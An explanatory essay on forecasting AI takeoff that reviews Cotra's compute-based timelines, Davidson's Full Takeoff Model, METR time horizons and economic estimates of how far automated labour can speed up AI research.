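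AI has produced work with checkable results far sooner than experts forecast. In 2023, survey respondents expected AI to need 22 years before it could prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. By 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry (Wiblin, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed.

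The surveys are therefore decent evidence that the whole job of an AI researcher is hard to automate, which Cotra didn't deny, but weak evidence against her claim that most of the job's tasks would be automated early.

### How the prediction has fared

AI became good at coding early, and faster than Cotra expected. METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. This is different from the horizon length in Cotra's formula.

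In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks at a 50% success rate. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the new Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of five to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and she now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

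According to Wiblin, coding agents became useful with almost no progress on the major advances that many people in the industry had said in 2025 were necessary for AI to do significant jobs. One of these was "continual learning", the ability to keep picking up new skills on the job, as people do. He attributes the agents' improvement to larger training runs and to reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check. He also notes that AI had advanced fastest where feedback was most plentiful, which is close to Cotra's reason for expecting AI development to suit short-horizon training.

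Models trained mostly on quick feedback can complete projects that would take a person weeks, partly because long projects break into short ones. Cotra had suggested something similar in 2020 about long pieces of reasoning. In 2026, she observed that debugging a single failing test is hard to divide among several people, but that most software projects lasting months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks or less. If AI agents can keep good records and divide the work among themselves, they may not need to handle anything longer than these tasks. She doubted that this would work completely, because breaking up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

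Another reason is that software is easy to check. This lets a model keep trying until it succeeds and, as Redwood Research points out, lets developers reward correct solutions in training. In two large software projects with easy checks, an AI system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work with little guidance. A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested comparing the AI's work on such projects with that of human workers who could also divide up the work. The reply was that the time horizon might then be only a few days.

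Research itself has been harder. Redwood Research gave the same system an AI R&D task, improving something that engineers had already optimised well. It made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

Cotra's point about quick checks applies to only some of the work at AI companies, as the same post describes it. An implementation of a precisely specified experiment or a new internal tool is often easy to check. But most machine-learning research at these companies needs either expensive experiments or much judgement to choose the idea, set up the test and interpret the result. A training run that takes weeks and costs millions of dollars gives slow feedback even though its result is a single number.

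Reliability also matters more for this kind of work. METR (2026) warns that a 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to AI, since some that are hard to check are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In July 2026, Wiblin thought that messy, long-running parts of AI research could lag behind software engineering by many years. Cotra was less pessimistic. In February she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and engineering by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. But she too said that AI was still worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

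However, her threshold doesn't require AI to do everything. Redwood Research argues that much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, so AI systems that resemble very fast engineers with unremarkable judgement could still speed up progress a good deal. People would supply ideas and some direction, as in the division of labour Cotra described in 2022.

This evidence supports the order of events she predicted more than her figures for training compute. The successful coding models were trained partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that can take far longer than a second, so their effective horizon depends on how many such tasks they trained on. Training at the scale at which people use these systems is usually too expensive, so for the longest projects developers have to rely on skills carrying over from shorter ones, which has worked well for coding. But if research judgement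 can develop only through training on month-long projects, even one such project per thousand training examples would raise the average horizon to about 40 minutes and cancel more than three of the four orders of magnitude.

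## How Davidson's model turns partial automation into faster progress

In Cotra's example of a tenfold speed-up, automated AI developers become available on a single date and research accelerates at once. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) replaced that date with a gradual process in which AI takes over research a few tasks at a time and each advance helps bring about the next. His Full Takeoff Model (FTM) is a computer simulation that builds on the training compute estimates of Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy.

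Davidson wanted to know how long "takeoff" would last, meaning the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a worker does with the brain. This includes working out which pipe to replace, but not fitting it. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year of making this a priority. AGI, as he defines it, can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing it.

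The starting point of 20% is somewhat arbitrary. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so AI at this level could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thought 5% would be too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach that level, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

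### One step of the simulation

The FTM moves forward in short time steps and repeats the same calculation in each:

1. Work out the effective compute in the largest training run, from the formula below.
2. Look up what share of tasks an AI trained with that much effective compute can perform, and check that there is enough computing power to run it in place of people.
3. Combine AI labour with human labour and equipment to find how much software R&D, hardware R&D and ordinary production gets done.
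4. Convert the R&D into better algorithms and cheaper computation, and the growth of the economy into more spending on training.
5. Start again with the new values.

The formula in the first step is:

Effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. In an example from the full version of Davidson's work, *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously, or about half an order of magnitude each year. At that rate, it takes 13 years to grow by six orders of magnitude.

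Bio Anchors works in much the same way up to this point, except that Cotra fixed the trends for software and hardware in advance. In the FTM, these trends depend on how much research people and AI systems do. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of all the research ever done on software makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. Each doubling of the total for hardware multiplies FLOP per dollar by about 32. Every doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, so progress in a field slows down unless its research effort keeps growing.

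AI can supply that extra effort. In its simplest form, the model combines human and AI labour like this:

Research input = L^(1 − f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks AI has taken over. As f rises from zero to one, research input shifts from depending only on L to depending only on C, which grows much faster. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds f × 100% to the growth of research input. Davidson expected the human workforce in software research to grow by about 25% a year, so AI becomes the larger source of growth once it does about a quarter of the tasks. After allowing for bottlenecks, he thought 35% of tasks was a more realistic threshold.

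Better algorithms feed back into research in two ways. They make the largest training run more effective, so AI can take over more tasks, and they let developers run more copies of the AI on the tasks it already does. Better chips have the same two effects, but more slowly, because someone has to manufacture them first.

Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are high enough. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. If this doubles the software's efficiency, the same chips can now run 2,000 of them. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it also takes a year. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if efficiency more than doubles, and later if it less than doubles. Davidson's figure was a 2.4-fold gain in efficiency per doubling of research, which is enough for acceleration,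 though he expected the returns to fall over time. This simple version also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

### From effective compute to a share of tasks

The second step replaces Cotra's single threshold with many. Davidson's best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. He took the higher figure from Cotra's median of about 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI, adding one order of magnitude because he considered AGI harder. He calls the four orders of magnitude between 10³² and 10³⁶ the effective FLOP gap.

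The simulation needs a threshold for every other share of tasks too, and the full report admits that the method for filling them in is "pretty hacky". The formula in the model's code gives these values for the best guess:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective FLOP needed |
|---|---|
| Automation begins | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
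| 100% | 10³⁶ |

Davidson set the thresholds for AI R&D slightly lower, for reasons similar to Cotra's. There is plenty of code for AI to learn from, and the work rarely involves handling physical objects. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it might have automated 40% of tasks in AI R&D.

These requirements are for training, and a developer can partly make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that longer thinking could lower the training requirement for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and that including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

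The model has another threshold when AI can automate 6% of tasks. AI this capable could add about $3 trillion a year to the world economy, and Davidson assumed that companies and governments would then "wake up" to its potential and invest more. In the table above, this happens at about 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP. From then on, human effort in software R&D grows at 25% a year instead of 20%, and in hardware R&D at 17% instead of about 4%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling, while worldwide spending on chips doubles every three years.

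Davidson based these rates on past growth in the semiconductor industry and on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. A single moment of awakening is a simplification. His best guess for its date, around 2034, soon looked too late because investors had begun to put far more money into AI by mid-2023, well before AI could do close to 6% of the world's cognitive work.

### The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

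No one has measured the effective FLOP gap, so Davidson began by setting an upper bound on it. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, that is less than 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the time, which used about 3 × 10²⁴. He also thought that 300 times as much compute as that run used would still not be enough to train an AI that could do 20% of tasks, so the gap is at most nine orders of magnitude.

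Evidence from human brains suggests a much smaller gap. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. It takes about 24 such increases to reach a brain ten times the size, which would add around 110 points. He thought a difference this large separates someone who could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks from someone who could do nearly all of them. If training compute rises with the square of a model's size, a model ten times as large needs 100 times the compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude. The extrapolation goes far beyond any real difference between people, and Davidson called it heroic.

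But the tasks that are hard for AI systems differ from those that are hard for people. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally, but it can do little besides arithmetic. Extrapolations of language-model performance implied that future models would master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. Davidson expected real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do, and took this as evidence for a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Horizon length could widen the gap further. If feedback after ten seconds is enough to learn the first 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks need feedback after a month, horizon length alone accounts for more than five orders of magnitude.

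He also thought the gap could be small because it is hard to automate only part of a job. An AI that writes presentations from a carefully formatted plan is of little use if nobody has time to write the plan. Businesses usually take decades to rearrange work around a new technology, and a takeoff of a few years would be too short for that. AI might therefore do little of most jobs until shortly before it could do them completely.

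Davidson weighed all this by judgement and settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude, with anything from about one to eight possible. The review *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to how he combined the evidence. The gap is meant to measure the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI. Comparisons of brain size treat ability as a single scale, so they can only show that the gap is at least a certain size. The reviewer points out that when several arguments each give a minimum, one should use the highest rather than average them.

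Separate sources of difficulty can also add up. AlphaStar, which was trained with reinforcement learning, needed about four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-1, a language model with a similar number of parameters. If tasks that need reinforcement learning vary as much as language tasks do, the hardest of them could require over eight orders of magnitude more training compute than the easiest language task.

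The reviewer seems to be right, and Davidson himself says in his report that the brain comparisons probably underestimate the gap. Later experience also suggests that AI's abilities are very uneven. By 2026 it could complete enormous software projects but was still poor at choosing research ideas. So four orders of magnitude is probably too low for the whole economy. The gap for AI research alone could be narrower, since research tasks vary less than tasks across the economy, but Davidson didn't use evidence about research to estimate it separately.

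### What automating part of the work is worth

The model also needs a rule for how much more research gets done when AI can do only some of the tasks. Under the rule METR used in its simpler forecast, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x) when AI takes over a share x of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest. This is the smallest possible boost, because replacing people on a task is only worthwhile if AI at least matches them.

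AI can do better than match people, because developers can run a great many copies. The benefit of this depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything up. The FTM represents it with a standard function from economics, known as constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Total output = (average of each task's output^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) describes how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. If ρ is very negative, extra work can't make up for the shortage at all. For example, thousands of extra programmers are useless when one person has to choose all the experiments. As ρ rises towards zero, extra programming helps more, and at zero there is no limit to how much it can help. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which means that the remaining human tasks slow research down a good deal, but AI can still help considerably.

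If AI does half the tasks in unlimited quantity, people produce twice as much on each of the other tasks. With ρ at −0.5, each human task contributes 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, to the average, and each AI task contributes almost nothing because its output is so large. The average over all tasks is about 0.35, and raising it to the power of −2 gives 8. Total output is therefore eight times what it was before automation, whereas it would only have doubled if AI had also produced just twice as much on each of its tasks.

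In general, the largest possible boost is 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ)). With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is three:

| Share automated (x) | Smallest boost, 1/(1 − x) | Largest boost, 1/(1 − x)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The range is wide, and the upper end depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were −1, the largest boost from automating 75% of tasks would be 16. Davidson chose his value of ρ from evidence he called only weakly relevant. The approach is well established in economics. Jones and Tonetti, for example, use a function of this kind to study automation in the United States over the past 70 years and to simulate a future in which AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

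The boosts in the table are to the amount of research done in a year, and progress speeds up by less. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Each discovery also makes the next one harder. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report's wider lessons, Davidson guesses how much faster progress will be once AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy. His guess is about 1.3 times as fast if AI has also automated 20% of AI R&D, which he considered conservative, and about 1.8 times as fast if it has automated 40%.

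Some of the work also can't be done by either AI or people, because hardware research needs laboratories and machines, and software research needs computing power for experiments. The FTM gives each of these inputs a fixed share of the tasks. Davidson's "wild guess" was that with unlimited AGIs but no extra equipment, hardware progress could become about 100 times faster, while the output of the whole economy could rise only about sixfold. How much a shortage of computing power for experiments limits software research is much disputed.

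### How long takeoff lasts

Davidson first estimated the length of takeoff without any help from AI. In this toy model, putting more of the world's chips into the largest training run covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three have to come from better algorithms, better chips and higher production of chips, which together supply about 0.4 a year. Takeoff then lasts about eight years. He compared this with the results of the full simulation:

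| Method | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model, no automation | 8 |
| FTM with best guesses, no automation | 12 |
| FTM with best guesses and automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

The drop from eight years to five understates what AI contributes, because the FTM also includes obstacles that the toy model ignores. When both versions include those obstacles, automation shortens takeoff from 12 years to five, making it about 2.5 times as fast on average. This effect is large but well short of the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's example, because AI does only part of the work for most of the period.

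The 10,000 simulations draw the parameters at random from the ranges Davidson considered plausible. Their median takeoff is shorter than his best guess for two reasons. First, a very large gap is impossible when AGI needs little compute, so the median gap is 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, in some simulations AI R&D is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in 10% of simulations and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. These figures leave out simulations in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the technical documentation, gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

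For tasks in software and hardware R&D, the median is longer, at 4.3 years, even though the model makes these tasks easier to automate. It is longer because the count starts earlier, when AI can do 20% of R&D tasks and has barely begun to speed up research. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it may have automated most of AI R&D, and progress is already fast, so the shorter figure leaves out some of the slow early years.

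The R&D figure is more relevant to Cotra's 2022 argument. If it is right, AI will be able to do a fifth of the work of AI research more than four years before it can do all of it, so forecasts of "automated AI research" can differ by years depending on how much of that work they require AI to do.

The length of takeoff also depends on how difficult AGI is to build. When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years for the whole economy and 3.7 for R&D. A lower requirement leaves less room for a large gap. It also means developers are still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can cross much of the gap by using a larger share.

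### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner.

Suppose that AGI needs 10³⁶ effective FLOP. If AI can do 20% of tasks only at 10³⁴, human researchers have to make almost all the progress up to that point. If AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³⁰, it can help with the remaining six orders of magnitude. Takeoff then begins much earlier and takes longer, but it also ends earlier. In Davidson's experiments with the model, narrowing the gap between 20% automation and AGI enough to make takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years.

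This is a more gradual version of Cotra's argument, and it is one reason the FTM's median date for AGI, 2043, is ten years earlier than Bio Anchors' date for transformative AI.

This rule holds when only the gap changes, but the model can't show whether the gap would change alone in the real world. A critic of the model pointed out that whatever makes the gap wide may also affect other parameters. For example, if takeoff is slow because AI is difficult to fit into existing work, the same difficulty might make it harder for AI to replace people in research. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowered ρ to −1.25 and removed the option of making up for a smaller training run with longer thinking, takeoff became slower and AGI came later.

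### Gaps and errors in the model

The same critic found a problem in the code that sets the thresholds. The formula works down from the requirement for AGI and spaces all the thresholds in proportion to the gap between that requirement and the one for 20% of tasks. If a user raises the compute requirement for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³², the requirement for 6% of tasks falls to a tenth of its former value, even though the change should not affect the easiest tasks. Investors then wake up to AI's potential about two and a half years sooner.

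This error comes from a simplification made for convenience, and the critic showed that tying the lower thresholds to the 20% mark fixes it. With these inputs, takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson defended the original by arguing that if tasks are close together above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. But he also expected the distance between 1% and 20% to be at least as large as the distance between 20% and 100%, and in the code it is at most half as large. The early stages of automation, when AI has only begun to help with research, are therefore the least reliable part of the simulation.

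The model doesn't include data. Takeoff could be slower than the FTM predicts if AI needs examples or training environments that take years to build, or faster if they are easy to produce. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, which argues for later dates, suggests that text written by AI could spoil the training data of later models, and that language models lack the abstract reasoning needed to replace people in most jobs. Both obstacles are possible in principle, but neither prevented AI's later progress in software, which relied heavily on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

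The same review argues that Davidson underestimated how much researchers get in each other's way. The model raises research input to a power, and with the default of 0.7, doubling the input makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The review proposes much stronger diminishing returns and shows that lowering the power to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess version. At 0.1, even ten times as much research input makes progress only 1.26 times as fast, so a five-year delay is surprisingly small. One commenter got a delay of two or three years with other settings, and doubted that the diminishing returns should apply to an AI that codes for existing researchers, since it would make them faster without adding more of them.

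The model also leaves out delays in putting AI to use and in moving people to new work when AI takes over their tasks. Davidson expected these delays to matter less in AI R&D than elsewhere, because AI companies can use their own models without waiting for customers or regulators. He partly allowed for them by choosing a smaller gap, but the reviewer who criticised his evidence for the gap doubted that this works. If it always takes a month to put an improvement to use, there is a limit to how fast the feedback loop can run, and choosing a smaller gap shortens takeoff without imposing that limit.

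The model also assumes that abilities improve smoothly as effective compute rises. Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%. The reviewer thought a jump was much more likely and cited chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning step by step. An improvement like this may let a model do new kinds of work, which is hard to express as a saving in FLOP.

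Treating algorithmic progress as a simple multiplier can also be misleading because a better algorithm may help more as training runs grow. The reviewer used published measurements in which transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, gained a larger advantage over an older type called LSTMs as compute increased. If that trend continued from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the multiplier would grow about 150-fold. One such change would then be worth about two more orders of magnitude at the scale of AGI than tests on existing models suggest, and a few more like it could bring AGI much sooner than the FTM predicts.

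Davidson adjusted his own forecast for some of these problems. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly to allow for jumps, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for practical delays. His final median takeoff times were three years for the whole economy and five for AI R&D. He gave a 10% chance that the R&D takeoff would last less than one year and a 10% chance that it would last more than 25.

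Later models have kept the feedback loop and changed other parts. Epoch AI, which programmed the FTM, later built GATE, a model of the whole economy in which investment pays for the computation used to train and run AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both models as using Cotra's method to set the compute requirement for AGI and then adding the effect of automated AI R&D. GATE therefore depends on that requirement, as the FTM does. Davidson found that the requirement affected the length of takeoff more than any other parameter, including the gap.

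The reviewer also suggested testing the FTM by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. This could reveal mistakes in how the model turns money and human research into better hardware and software. It would be a weak test of the feedback from automation, because AI did almost none of the research in those years.

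## How far automated labour speeds up AI research

Cotra's lower threshold brings transformative AI forward by years only if AI labour makes progress many times faster. One reader of her 2022 revision doubted that it would, because computing power was also a major limit on AI research. Cotra had mentioned that AI was improving faster than forecasters expected on a set of benchmarks. The reader replied that most of the surprise came from two of them, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The record scores on both came from fairly simple, mostly unoriginal techniques combined with a huge amount of compute, and automating the researchers' work would not have made the computers faster.

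The reader allowed one exception, which is that human labour limits how quickly people can make the computers themselves faster by designing hardware and writing specialised algorithms for large training runs. But companies keep much of this work private, so AI has less of it to learn from than it has of ordinary code.

### Labour and experiment compute

Besides labour, researchers need experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two with the same kind of function that Davidson used for tasks in his Full Takeoff Model (FTM):

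Research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is the combined labour of people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The new quantity, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. When σ is above one, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below one, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research effort however much labour is added. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

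In a hypothetical example, labour and compute have equal weight and both start at one, so research effort also starts at one. AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same.

- **Weak substitution:** With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1. The labour term falls from 1 to 0.01, the average of the two terms is 0.505, and research effort is 1/0.505, or about 2.
- **Strong substitution:** With σ at 2, ρ is 0.5. The labour term rises from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5, and research effort is 5.5², or about 30.

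The table adds intermediate values. Its last column raises research effort to the power of 0.7, the FTM's default, to account for researchers duplicating each other's work.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Speed of software progress with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 | 4.1 |
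| 1 | 10 | No limit | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | No limit | 11 |

Davidson's choice of −0.5 for ρ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67. Of these values, only an elasticity of 2 gives the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's example, but complements can still allow a large speed-up. At an elasticity of 0.9, a 100-fold increase in labour makes software progress about four times as fast, which is still far below the ceiling.

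### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, researchers' pay rose and the price of a FLOP fell steeply. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have moved heavily towards compute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database, pay from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting AI chips.

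The analysis has two versions. The one that counts raw compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could replace compute easily. The other counts "frontier experiments", meaning how many training runs as large as its main ones a company could do with its experiment compute. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

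The two versions disagree because, relative to researchers' pay, the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose, as the largest training runs grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured by the falling price of a FLOP, this looks like a switch to the cheaper input, which implies that compute and labour are substitutes. Measured by the rising price of an experiment, it implies that they are complements, because companies were presumably spending more on compute that they could not do without.

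The data on experiment compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of R&D compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimated elasticity would not change, but if the ratio changed over time, it could.

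The assumption especially weakens the frontier version. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show how companies would respond to a change. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The raw-compute version has better data but doesn't account for the possibility that larger models may need larger experiments. Together, the estimates are weak evidence on whether the true elasticity is above or below one.

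The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour matters most for whether progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below one rules this out unless each improvement in algorithms makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off runaway progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, historical studies of software, including the Forethought paper on AI R&D automation, don't find such an effect.

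### Getting more out of each experiment

The objection about compute is weaker if AI can learn more from each experiment than people do. Extra labour can go into designing experiments more carefully, choosing between them and trying ideas on small models first. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version has a parameter for how well results from small experiments carry over to full size. If experiments a thousandth of the size of a main training run are reliable enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many as it could at full size. Whitfill and Wu hold the parameter constant, in effect assuming that AI researchers are no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments.

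Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments well and drawing the right conclusions, works like extra compute. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to make a discovery in effect has twice the compute. In early 2026, Redwood Research expected AI to take at least several more years to match the best human experts in research taste. It also described an extreme case in which AI's judgement stays the same but AI does easily checked software tasks a trillion times more cheaply than people. Research would then probably speed up enormously, perhaps through vast numbers of tiny experiments.

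In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rule for moderate increases:

Speed of software progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so it puts no ceiling on the speed-up. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and he thinks the exponent on labour could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. With compute fixed, making labour 30 times as fast speeds up software progress 2.8-fold if the exponent is 0.3 and 11-fold if it is 0.7.

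Training compute could also limit progress, even if AI researchers needed very few experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. Further improvements, including those from automated research, then have no effect until the company buys more chips.

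But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If training compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms. Past data can't show how many of those exist.

### Diminishing returns

In Davidson's model, even if experiments are not a constraint, fully automated research keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of all the research ever done yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. If it yields r doublings, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The same chips can by then run twice as many AI researchers, so the work takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long, which is less time only if r is greater than 1.

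Davidson's figure of a 2.4-fold gain corresponds to an r of 1.26, at which each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes r exactly one. But the published estimates of algorithmic progress they collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover everything. If research effort still triples, r ranges from 0.4 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with progress either fizzling out rapidly or accelerating strongly.

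Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research needs two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI has taken over. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks humans still do eventually limit the pace of research, while improving only capability means a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

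The tasks that only humans can do limit research output, and this limit follows the same formula as in Davidson's model. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the limit is about 6 times what the staff would produce alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, the limit therefore rises very quickly, but output approaches it only if there is enough AI labour.

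Progress accelerates indefinitely only if the returns to efficiency improvements and to capability improvements are both above one. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. They hold in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and for training, so 49% is the chance of indefinite acceleration if neither shortage limits progress.

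An r below one would still allow a long burst of fast progress. Suppose that software efficiency used to double every year, and automation suddenly makes research ten times faster, so the next doubling takes about five weeks. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Efficiency would still double eight times in a little under three years, a 250-fold improvement, before progress slowed to its old speed. This supports Cotra's claim that automation could bring AI scientists much sooner, provided that the initial speedup is tenfold.

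The burst could be much shorter if AI improves only some parts of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute at first. If AI makes one of them need 100 times less, the total falls by only about half. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at best become twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where it can easily check its own results, and the parts it can't improve will then account for nearly all the remaining compute.

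### Growth through the wider economy

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that broad automation of the economy, rather than automation of R&D, would drive growth. AI that does ordinary jobs raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. This growth could continue even if experiments were short of compute and software improvements were running out, because the stock of chips would no longer be fixed.

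Cunningham and colleagues include both routes in one model. Each feedback loop has a strength, and progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths add up to more than one. For example, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 would together produce acceleration, though neither route would be enough alone. Someone who accepts Erdil and Barnett's view of the economy can therefore still expect automated research to matter, and may need it to explain an acceleration.

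The usual reply to an argument like theirs is that the economic route is slower, as Cunningham and colleagues also expect. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but chips need factories, power and buildings. Wiblin reports that in 2026 the world's supply of AI compute was tripling annually, while the number of machines that print the chips was growing by only about 20%. Demand had grown so fast that renting a 2022 chip cost 50% more than it had the previous December.

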